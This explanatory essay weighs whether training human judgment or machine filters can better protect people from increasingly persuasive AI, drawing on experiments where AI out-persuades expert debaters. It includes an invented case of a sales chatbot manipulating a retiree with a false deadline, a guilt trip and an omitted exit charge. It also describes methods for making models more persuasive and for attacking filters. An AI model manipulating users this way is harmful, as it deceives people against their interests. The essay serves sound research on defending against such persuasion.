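# Can stronger human judgment keep pace with superhuman AI persuaders, or are machine filters needed?

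## Two ways to protect people from persuasive AI

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what a person believes or does, most often through written conversation. The system, or persuader, may be a political campaign's chatbot, a sales agent or a general-purpose assistant, and anyone may set its goal. Researchers have proposed two kinds of defence. Boosting strengthens a person's own judgment through training, practice or knowledge of persuasion tactics. Filtering places a second machine between the person and the persuader, which reads the persuader's messages and warns about, annotates, rewrites or blocks them. The dispute is over whether boosting can keep up as persuaders improve, or whether only filtering can.

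In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems were often at least as effective as non-experts at changing people's views. By June, AI had also out-persuaded championship debaters and professional canvassers in the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Consumer education, media literacy lessons and sales law were all developed with human persuaders in mind, and they may not protect people from a machine that outperforms the best of them. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025), a review of research on strengthening judgment, leaves for future work the question of how this approach can help people deal with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

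### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person can at least in theory resist, which distinguishes it from coercion. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The definition of manipulative AI output covers the output and its likely effect but not intent, so applying it doesn't require establishing what a chatbot meant.

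They also concede that the line is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach, for example, may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry substantially revised in March 2026, shows that philosophers have trouble defining manipulation even in theory. Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance by influencing people in ways they do not notice. That definition fits subliminal advertising but misses nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which the target usually notices. Widening it to include every non-rational influence catches too much, since graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking work through fear and are not obviously manipulative. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, the planting of false beliefs or unfitting emotions,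 but this also misses nagging. Still others define it as pressure short of coercion, which clearly includes nagging but leaves out pure misdirection. Counting either trickery or pressure as manipulation covers most of the examples but leaves open why the two deserve a single name.

Truthful persuasion is difficult to defend against. Some evidence suggests that more patients will choose an operation if the surgeon quotes a 90 percent survival rate instead of a 10 percent fatality rate, though both statements are true. A seller can mislead with accurate facts by choosing which ones to present. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it packs into a conversation, which most accounts would not count as manipulation so long as the claims are true. A defence aimed only at tricks might leave that advantage largely intact.

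A workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment, rather than by offering reasons they can inspect.

### Boosting and nudging

The word "boost" comes from behavioural public policy, the use of psychology in designing government measures. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) defines boosts as interventions that "target competences rather than immediate behavior", in contrast to nudges, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised in 2008. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that steers people predictably, while leaving every option open and the financial incentives much as they were. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension plan, which leads many people to save because they do nothing. A boost with the same aim might teach simple rules for handling money, or help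 people practise picturing themselves in old age, and then let them decide how much to save. The pension nudge works even on people who never notice it, but a boost needs their attention and cooperation, so its purpose has to be open to them and they can turn it down.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing nudges from boosts by removing the measure. It was probably a nudge if behaviour returns to where it was, and more likely a boost if the improvement lasts.

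Some boosts do not last either. Herzog and Hertwig illustrate this with a medical problem. At a clinic, 10 percent of walk-in patients have sepsis. Of those with sepsis, 80 percent show a particular set of symptoms, and so do 10 percent of those without it. The task is to work out how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. People do badly on such problems when given percentages and better when given counts. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those show the symptoms; of the other 90, 9 show them too. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis, or 47 percent. Giving a doctor the counts is a short-term boost, which helps with that problem only. Teaching the doctor to turn percentages into counts is a long-term boost, the only kind that would pass the removal test. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught people to do this in under two hours and found no drop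 in performance about three months later.

The boost against manipulation that researchers discuss most is inoculation, or prebunking, which teaches people manipulation tactics through weakened examples before they meet the real thing. Another is lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar website to search for what others say about its source. Professional fact-checkers do this, and ordinary readers can learn to do it too. Herzog and Hertwig expect boosts to do little for people who lack the ability or motivation to adopt them, and warn that boosts may therefore widen the gap between better and worse educated people.

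### Filters, from warning to blocking

Filters differ in how much they leave the user to decide. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second language model gives the user non-binding advice during a conversation, "instead of blocking AI actions or rewriting conversations". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that annotates a conversation as it happens, exposing and explaining an AI agent's manipulative tactics and incentives. Both filters are advisory, so the user still sees the original message and makes the decision.

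A substituting filter replaces the reader's judgment with its own. *Proactive Defense* (2025) describes one made of two AI agents. A detector lists the fallacies in a text, and a defender rewrites the text to correct them while keeping the information. The defender is instructed to return the new text without explanations, so a person who saw only the result would have no record of what had changed. Blocking goes furthest, because it keeps the whole message from reaching the person, as a spam filter does with junk mail.

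Boosting and filtering overlap. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that warnings, reminders and nutrition labels largely overlap with short-term boosts. An alert from a warden model is also a warning, so an advisory filter is close to a short-term boost delivered by a machine. Herzog and Hertwig go further and count some self-imposed barriers as boosts. Their example is one sec, a phone app that interrupts the user for a few seconds whenever she tries to open an app she has said she wants to open less. After six weeks, users opened the chosen apps 57 percent less. Herzog and Hertwig consider this a boost because the user sets the barrier up, knows about it and can undo it. A filter that a person installs and configures for herself fits that description fairly well, even if it blocks things.

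The borrowing also goes the other way, since *Proactive Defense* bases its rewriting agent on inoculation theory. But it is hard to see how readers learn to recognise a tactic from a text that no longer contains it.

Two questions separate the cases better than the labels do. The first is who judges the message as it is read. That depends on how the filter is used, not only on its design, because a user who obeys every alert without looking at the message has handed over her judgment even if the filter only advises. The second is whether she can spot the tactics unaided once the filter is switched off. If she has learned to do so, the filter has also trained her, but if she is as easily persuaded as before, it only substituted for her judgment.

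### Resistance and discernment

Much of the disagreement depends on what a defence is supposed to achieve. It could build resistance, which makes people less moved by all persuasion, good or bad, or discernment, which makes them less moved by bad arguments but still open to good ones.

Experiments can distinguish resistance from discernment only if they test sound arguments as well as misleading ones. Researchers usually measure persuasion as the average shift in belief or attitude that a conversation causes, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, relative to a comparison group. Suppose that people without any protection shift 10 points after a sound argument and 10 after a misleading one. A course that reduces both shifts to 4 points has produced resistance, while a course that reduces only the shift after the misleading argument to 4 has produced discernment.

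Discernment seems a better goal than resistance to all persuasion, because a person who believes nothing she hears is safe from fraud but also rejects her doctor's good advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* accordingly treats exposing manipulation without "encouraging indiscriminate distrust" as a design problem. But discernment requires people to tell good arguments from bad, and Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that they can. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Where people cannot tell, resistance may be the best protection available. It may also be sensible where one mistake is much worse than the other, since turning down a good investment usually costs far less than accepting a fraudulent one.

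### A retiree and a sales chatbot

An invented case shows how the defences differ. A retired woman in the European Union keeps 80,000 euros in a savings account that pays 1 percent while prices rise by 3 percent, so the money loses roughly 1,600 euros of purchasing power a year. A sales chatbot on a finance company's website correctly points this out, then urges her to move the whole sum into a ten-year savings plan. It falsely says the offer ends at midnight and asks whether she really wants to leave her grandchildren less than she could. It never mentions that withdrawing the money within the first five years costs 8 percent, or 6,400 euros. She would benefit from moving part of her savings to a better rate, but not from locking up all of it.

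The false deadline is manipulation by almost any definition. The question about the grandchildren could be seen as either a guilt trip or a fair reminder of something she cares about. The exit charge is the most expensive item, and it is missing from the screen.

Suppose she has had a boost, in this case a short course on sales tactics. She recognises the deadline as a pressure trick, looks up what others say about the company, and asks what it costs to leave the plan. To do this, she has to remember the course in the middle of a fluent conversation. The course also has to have covered omissions, because she has nothing to recognise when the chatbot leaves something out. If she concluded from the course that she should never trust a chatbot, she will dismiss the point about inflation along with the rest.

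An advisory filter would put notes beside the chat, for example that the company makes this offer every day or that nobody has mentioned exit charges. She would not have to remember anything, but she would have to read the notes and believe them over a persuader that has been pleasant to her for fifteen minutes. If the filter also flagged every emotional phrase, she might learn to ignore all the notes.

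A substituting filter requires even less effort from her. It could end the conversation, but then she would never hear that her savings are shrinking. It could instead edit the sales pitch, removing mentions of the deadline and the grandchildren and adding the exit charge. She would then read a calmer pitch without knowing who edited it or what was removed, so a filter that was badly built, or built to serve someone else's interests, could mislead her as easily as the chatbot could.

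Suppose, finally, that nothing helps and she signs. A cancellation period is an institutional defence, a rule that limits what persuasion can achieve without relying on her judgment in the moment or on a personal filter. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) has applied since 19 June 2026 to financial services sold at a distance, which include banking, investments and personal pensions, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union. Consumers can withdraw with a single click within 14 days, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament ratifies provisional interinstitutional agreement on directive on distance contracts*. If the seller gave her the contract information less than a day before she signed, the seller must also remind her of this right between one and seven days afterwards, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Distance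 marketing reforms finalised likely to apply mid 2026*. Because the seller uses a chatbot, she can also ask for a human being, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. Assuming that the right of withdrawal covers this plan, she has two weeks in which a daughter or a neighbour may ask about exit charges. The rule doesn't change the conversation itself, and it doesn't help her if she is still convinced when the two weeks end.

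### The two positions

Those who favour filters argue that human attention, memory and reading speed have limits that training can't raise very far, while persuaders keep getting faster and more capable. A machine that reads on a person's behalf can improve as the persuaders do. They conclude that boosting human judgment may help for a while, but only filters can keep pace.

Critics of filters reply that a filter is also an AI system, and that its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its user wants, is as uncertain as the persuader's. A user who installs one therefore only shifts their trust from one machine to another. These critics would rather strengthen people's own judgment, which people can still use when the filter is wrong or works for someone else.

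## The argument from the limits of human cognition

Set out in steps, the case for filters reads:

1. A person's attention, memory and speed at checking claims are roughly fixed.
2. Training makes people harder to persuade, but only up to a ceiling.
3. Persuaders keep getting more capable.
4. Machines that check a persuader's messages can improve just as fast.
5. So only filters can keep pace with persuaders.

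### Where the argument comes from

*Persuasion Tools*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, contains parts of this argument. It opens with a quotation from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. He imagined systems that could take any conclusion and any target audience and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. He thought that once such systems existed, nobody could join a discussion, online or offline, without the risk that someone would hijack their values. In a second quotation, a writer who signs as Benquo asks whether most people already live in such a world, where taking arguments at face value is "a security vulnerability". Benquo suggests that without "trusted filters", they would dismiss elaborate arguments out of hand.

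Neither writer makes the whole case in these passages. Wei Dai describes the threat without offering a remedy, and Benquo's trusted filters could be people, institutions or machines. Kokotajlo labels the essay speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse but not ruined.

The argument ultimately implies that only two defences can last. Either AI systems learn to tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones and filter out the merely persuasive ones, or people communicate only with humans and machines they trust.

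Some academic writers accept the threat without concluding that machine filters are needed. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) argue that AI will shift persuasive power towards whoever has the money, data and expertise to use it, and that persuasion at scale could contribute to people losing control of their own future. The four remedies they examine are prohibition, identification of AI agents, truthful AI and legal measures, which don't include a personal filter. They think none of the four will be airtight and call on individuals and governments to take active steps.

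### What training can change

People cannot learn to read ten times faster or to hold fifty claims in mind. But these limits also constrain the persuader, because a chatbot that writes a thousand pages a minute gains little from its speed if a person reads only one page. The chatbot's advantage comes from claims taking longer to check than to read.

Suppose a sales pitch contains 20 factual claims, 4 of them false. A reader might finish it in four minutes but need three minutes to check each claim, or an hour for all of them. If she instead checks five claims at random, which takes fifteen minutes, she has a 72 percent chance of finding at least one false one. That may be reason enough to distrust the seller. Spot checks don't reveal omissions, however, so she would still miss an exit charge that the pitch left out.

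Training can therefore improve judgment by changing how people use their memory and attention, without expanding either. Lateral reading, for example, improves judgment without making people read faster.

It is hard to say how far training could eventually improve people's judgment. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, points out that people learned much of their scepticism from their culture, including a suspicion of advertising that developed over the twentieth century. A ceiling found after an hour's training may therefore be well below what a society can learn over decades. But people may not have decades to adapt to AI persuaders, and learning from experience requires feedback. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot may never discover the mistake, whereas the buyer of a bad used car finds out when it breaks down.

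### A simple model

A small model shows what happens if training has a ceiling and persuaders do not. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let *d* be the persuasive effect of a conversation in points, and let *r* be the share of that effect that boosting removes. What remains is

*d*(1 − *r*).

If *d* is 10 points and *r* is 48 percent, a reduction that one experiment on boosting achieved, people still move 5.2 points. Now let a better persuader multiply the effect by a factor *g*. The remainder becomes *gd*(1 − *r*). For it to equal the original *d*, boosting must reach

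*r* = 1 − 1/*g*.

If the boost stays at 48 percent, trained people will move as far as untrained people used to once the persuader's effect has grown to about 1.9 times its original size. To hold them at 5.2 points, the boost *r* would have to rise to 1 − 0.52/*g* as the persuader's effect grows by a factor of *g*.

| Growth in the persuader's effect (*g*) | Share boosting must remove to return to 10 points | Share boosting must remove to stay at 5.2 points |
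| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 75% | 87% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% |

The requirement rises quickly and then levels off near 100 percent, where each further percentage point is presumably harder to gain. This is, in brief, the argument that advocates of machine filters make.

A shift in belief matters most when it changes what someone does. Suppose the retired woman with the savings chatbot starts at 55 on a scale of how sure she is that the plan is right for her, and signs if she passes 70. The original persuader takes her to 65, so she doesn't sign. One twice as strong takes her to 75 without training, but only to about 65 with the 48 percent boost from training. One three times as strong takes her just past 70 even with the boost. The training therefore protects her if the persuader's effect doubles, but not if it triples. That protection may be worth having if the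 next doubling is years away, and much less so if it is months away. Experiments can measure how fast the effect has grown.

The model assumes that *r* stays the same as the persuader improves. But *r* could fall if the persuader switches to tactics the training did not cover, for instance by dropping the fake deadline and relying on the missing exit charge. It could also rise if people get used to chatbots as they got used to advertisements.

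The model also assumes that *g* has no ceiling, which cannot be true. Somebody who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale can move at most 50 points. A 10-point effect can therefore grow at most fivefold, and boosting never has to remove more than 80 percent of the effect to bring it back to 10 points. The real ceiling may be much lower, because people may let others move them only so far.

### Whether susceptibility has a limit

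Evolution gives a reason to expect such limits, since ancestors whom any stranger could talk into anything would have fared badly. Dan Sperber and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people have dedicated mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance". In Maynard's summary, these mechanisms work alongside comprehension and continuously check what someone is saying for reasons to doubt it. They respond to signs of the speaker's competence and good will, to past reliability, to hesitation or misplaced confidence, and to whether a claim fits what the listener already knows.

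Maynard also draws on Hugo Mercier, who collected extensive evidence that most historical campaigns of propaganda, advertising and religious conversion achieved little, and that people tend to be sceptical of new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. This counts against the idea that words can persuade anyone of anything. But a poster or broadcast delivers the same message to everybody and cannot answer objections, so the record of mass persuasion is weaker evidence about a chatbot that replies to each person's doubts.

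A chatbot can also become a familiar source. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft originally developed and designed to keep conversations going. According to an in-house study, its sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text conversations between people. Burtell and Woodside worry that a trusted companion could later recommend a restaurant that has paid for the mention, or cast doubt on a political candidate after a televised debate.

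The economist Bryan Caplan argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that persuasion has limits. He was confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. The claim is plausible but narrow, because it concerns one very short message and an act that most people resist more strongly than almost any other. It doesn't rule out a persuader that gets someone to sign a bad contract after three weeks of friendly conversation. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed that a machine's ability to manipulate people is limited, but added that nobody knows exactly where the limits lie.

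Wiblin then raised a separate worry, that machines no more capable than people could come to outnumber them because software can be copied. A limit on individual susceptibility would not remove this worry, since a chatbot only as convincing as a good human salesperson could still hold millions of conversations at once. In the model, *g* would stay at 1 while the number of people exposed to *d* kept growing. A boost can handle that if enough people get it.

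### Refusing to be moved

People can also defend themselves against a persuader of any strength by ignoring arguments they cannot check. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues for this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit supposed collisions and near misses between planets, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and the replies to the rebuttals convinced him too. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Each had overwhelming evidence for a theory that contradicted all the others, so at least some of the arguments that convinced him had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to go along with the professors.

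Alexander argues that this is the correct response by the rules of probability. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, and a listener should keep the opinion she started with.

The same reasoning applies to the retired woman. Suppose that 20 of every 100 savings plans sold by chatbot would suit her. A mediocre chatbot makes a convincing case for 18 of those 20, but also for 24 of the 80 that would not suit her. When a pitch convinces her, the chance that the plan suits her is 18 in 42, or 43 percent, up from 20 percent before she heard it. A more persuasive chatbot makes a convincing case for 90 percent of the suitable plans and 90 percent of the unsuitable ones. Now 18 suitable plans and 72 unsuitable ones sound convincing, so the chance is 18 in 90, or 20 percent, and she learns nothing about whether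 a plan suits her from finding the pitch convincing.

So a persuader that can make anything sound right should move a well-informed listener less than a mediocre persuader would. In the model, the listener can set *r* to 100 percent, which makes the remainder zero however large *g* becomes. This is a serious problem for the claim that training can only raise resistance to a ceiling, because anyone willing and able to stop listening can resist completely.

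But she also rejects the 18 good plans, so refusing everything gives her complete resistance and no discernment. The cognitive limits that filter advocates describe therefore apply to discernment rather than resistance. People may be unable to separate good arguments from bad ones as fast as a machine can produce them, but they can always reject both. The argument for filters is stronger if its second premise says that training raises *discernment* only up to a ceiling.

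Alexander acknowledges that the policy has costs. He applies it only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. He also thinks society needs some people who never learn to shut out strange arguments. They are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but only they can notice when a belief everyone shares is wrong. People who refuse to be persuaded may also be protecting a bad opinion they already hold, since in some circles, he remarks, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

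Refusal still leaves people dependent on somebody. Alexander defers to archaeology professors, and he describes doctors who ignore exciting new studies until institutions have sifted them. These institutions are human filters, but they are slow and do not cover every pitch a chatbot might make. A machine filter would have an advantage there. But the woman could also manage without one if she asked an independent adviser or insisted on a written list of charges before considering the plan. Either step would give her evidence that does not depend on how well the chatbot argues.

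His accidental experiment with the cranks also suggests a test for when refusal is sensible. Somebody who finds a case convincing can look for an equally skilled case for the opposite conclusion. If both convince her, her sense of conviction is a poor guide to the truth on that subject. Chatbots make this test easy, although she would have to run it on a system the seller doesn't own.

### Inputs that bypass reasoning

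The persuasion discussed so far looks like ordinary conversation, in which someone builds trust, selects facts and makes arguments. A listener can notice this and decide to leave. A different worry is that some inputs change what people believe or do without engaging their reasoning. Machine-learning systems have this weakness. They can be badly wrong about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause such errors, often in ways a person would barely notice.

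People have comparable weaknesses in perception. In one well-known illusion, two chess sets of identical colour appear against different backgrounds, which make one look black and the other white. The sets still look different even after a viewer confirms with image-editing software that their colours match.

Judgments of truth can go wrong in a similar way, because statements feel truer when they are easier to process. Maynard cites experiments by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, who found that this happens even when people already know something that contradicts the statement, and by Lena Nadarevic and André Aßfalg, who found that it persists despite an explicit warning. Choices can be influenced this way too, as when a surgeon quotes a survival rate instead of a fatality rate.

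These effects are real, but they are far weaker than a sentence that could take control of somebody. They shift a person's judgment, and the person can still reconsider it. Stronger claims have a poor record, and the most famous, that subliminal messages raised Coca-Cola sales at a cinema in 1957, was fabricated.

Searching for more powerful inputs would also be harder with people than with software. An attacker who has a copy of an AI model can try millions of inputs on it and keep whatever works, but nobody can copy a person. A company with millions of users could still learn what works on similar people, and human data seems to matter for this. Burtell and Woodside describe an AI agent that learned the strategy game Diplomacy only by playing against itself and did extremely badly against bots trained on human games. Its successor, Meta's Cicero, predicted what other players intended, wrote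 its messages accordingly, and came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 human players. But Cicero persuaded people by negotiating with them, so its success isn't evidence that it found a way around their reasoning.

The same asymmetry is a problem for filters. A filter is software, so anyone who obtains a copy can attack it in private as often as they like.

If inputs that bypass reasoning do exist, they would strengthen the case for substituting filters. Training people to spot bad arguments would help little against such inputs, and an advisory filter would only add a note to a message the user had already seen. A substituting filter that paraphrased every message before the user saw it might remove the effect, if the effect depended on exact wording or sound. Paraphrasing would do much less against ordinary persuasion, because a misleading selection of facts still misleads when reworded.

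### Fluent assistants

Maynard proposes a more ordinary way that AI could get past people's defences. When a person speaks fluently about a difficult subject, she has usually thought about it, because fluency is hard to achieve without knowledge. Patience and warmth also take effort, so they are some evidence of a speaker's motives. A chatbot produces all of these easily, whether or not what it writes is true. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The fluency is genuine, but it doesn't indicate what it would in a person. People exercise vigilance by looking for reasons to doubt a claim, and they accept it provisionally if they find none. They may therefore accept what a fluent, helpful source with no visible self-interest tells them.

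This would weaken refusal as well as training, because both depend on people noticing persuasion. People become more critical when they recognise a sales pitch, but a conversation with an assistant about where to keep their savings may not feel like one.

Maynard goes further and speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others, because they use AI more, trust themselves to catch its mistakes, and are better at finding reasons for beliefs they already hold. He cites work by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people with stronger numerical skills were more politically polarised, apparently because they used those skills to defend their own side. If he is right, training could leave some people more confident without making them safer. He concedes that heavy use might also teach these users to judge AI better.

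Maynard acknowledges that the hypothesis is untested. It concerns assistants designed to be helpful, and he explicitly excludes deliberate manipulation. He expects the effect to weaken when users know that a system may be trying to mislead them, are consciously making an important decision, know the subject well, or compare several sources. Training or clear labels could bring about most of these conditions. On his account, people could therefore learn to be vigilant with AI, even if it may often fail to trigger their vigilance automatically.

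His account also poses a problem for advocates of filters. One danger he describes is that people hand over evaluation itself by asking an AI whether an argument is good or a source trustworthy, and filters are designed to make those judgments for them. A filter built on a language model would also be fluent, patient and apparently disinterested, and its users might accept its verdicts for the same poor reasons.

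### Whether checking can keep up

Machine checking could plausibly improve as fast as persuasion, because whoever builds the filter can use the same advances that produce a better persuader. Caplan made a similar point about computer security to 80,000 Hours. He said that an AI that could hack into servers around the world would come with an AI that could defend them, and that the outcome would depend on which improved faster. He had no strong intuition about which would.

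AI persuaders may be easier to improve than the filters meant to guard against them. A developer can train a persuader by asking people whether they have changed their minds, which almost anybody can answer. To train a filter, the developer has to know which arguments deserved to change their minds. Someone can look up the answer for an exit charge or an interest rate, but a medical claim may take an expert to judge. On moral and political arguments even the experts may disagree, and there is no agreed standard of correctness to train on.

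The distinction between rational and manipulative persuasion, which a filter is supposed to enforce, may not be sharp either. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion and deception, leaves open whether the distinction will hold up and treats that as partly an empirical question. A filter could therefore keep pace with AI persuaders on checkable facts but fall behind on the selection of facts and on contested values. Tests in which weaker systems check stronger ones provide direct evidence of how large that gap is.

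Even if a filter kept pace with superhuman persuaders, that would not show that only filters can. For example, a right to cancel a purchase works the same way however persuasive the chatbot is, provided the buyer changes her mind in time.

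## Experiments on how persuasive AI is and why

The case for filters depends on how much AI persuaders change people's views and how fast that effect is growing. Researchers measure the effect by randomly assigning people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation.

### AI against expert humans

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments comparing AI with the strongest human persuaders they could recruit. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers preregistered each one, filing their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, listeners rated one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, then exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it. Half of these conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a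 human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The 87 tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over three weeks to change strangers' minds. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues themselves, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

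| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved listeners by about 13 points, and the researchers found no individual human who did better. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. This may mean that knowledge protects people, but the smaller lead doesn't show how far informed listeners moved.

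*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared AI with human persuasion in an experiment that began in August 2025. On immigration, all four models tested had a larger effect than the human comparison.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who did. The bonus was small, though, and people may be harder to persuade when the decision costs them more.

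### Speed and the number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. Over eight hours, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19 percent longer and their conversations contained 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses AI's results from all three.)

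The paper concludes that training humans does not appear to close the gap. Only persuaders received training in these experiments, so the result is not evidence against boosting, which would train the listeners.

The researchers had more success when they slowed the AI down. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, so the AI had much higher throughput, the amount of content a persuader delivers in a given time. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, it tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

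The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Listeners rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood fell less, by about 7 points.

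This is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can write and how fast, but weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason. The researchers limited length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims independently. They also don't know why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include one that matters to the listener, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Training could plausibly teach people to discount the length of a list, but it would be harder to teach them to dismiss a claim that answers their own concern, and they might be wrong to do so.

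Six replies of 294 words total about 1,760 words, which take about seven minutes to read. Checking 37 claims at three minutes each would take nearly two hours. This supports the filter advocates' view that the problem is checking the claims rather than reading the text.

### Whether listeners notice false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check persuaders' claims against web sources. They found a correlation of only 0.05 between a persuader's inaccuracy and listeners' sense of being lied to, which is the finding most damaging to the case for unaided judgment. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes in attitude.

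Suspicion of lying is an imperfect measure of discernment, because a listener may doubt a claim without thinking the speaker invented it. The listeners also had little reason to check anything, since a mistaken opinion had no consequences for them. And because they were untrained, the result shows the baseline judgment that boosting would have to improve, but not how much training could improve it.

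### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments on how developers could make an AI system more persuasive. The researchers had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and varied the models' size, training, instructions and knowledge of the listener.

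Persuasiveness rose steadily but modestly with model size, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably about the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

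The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. They built a second model that predicted how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open models, which anyone can download and modify. One small open model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build an effective persuader without a leading developer's largest model, and safeguards built into those models wouldn't restrain it.

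Personalising the model's arguments with information about the listener, such as age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion, added a surprisingly small 0.4 points on average, but the evidence on personalisation is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger 2025 experiments, however, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

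Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. The effect was below 8.3 points when models followed established techniques such as moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values.

The changes that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue using facts, the checkers rated 62 percent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones. But false claims didn't seem to be what made GPT-4o persuasive. David Rand, a co-author, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more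 compelling than truth." When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

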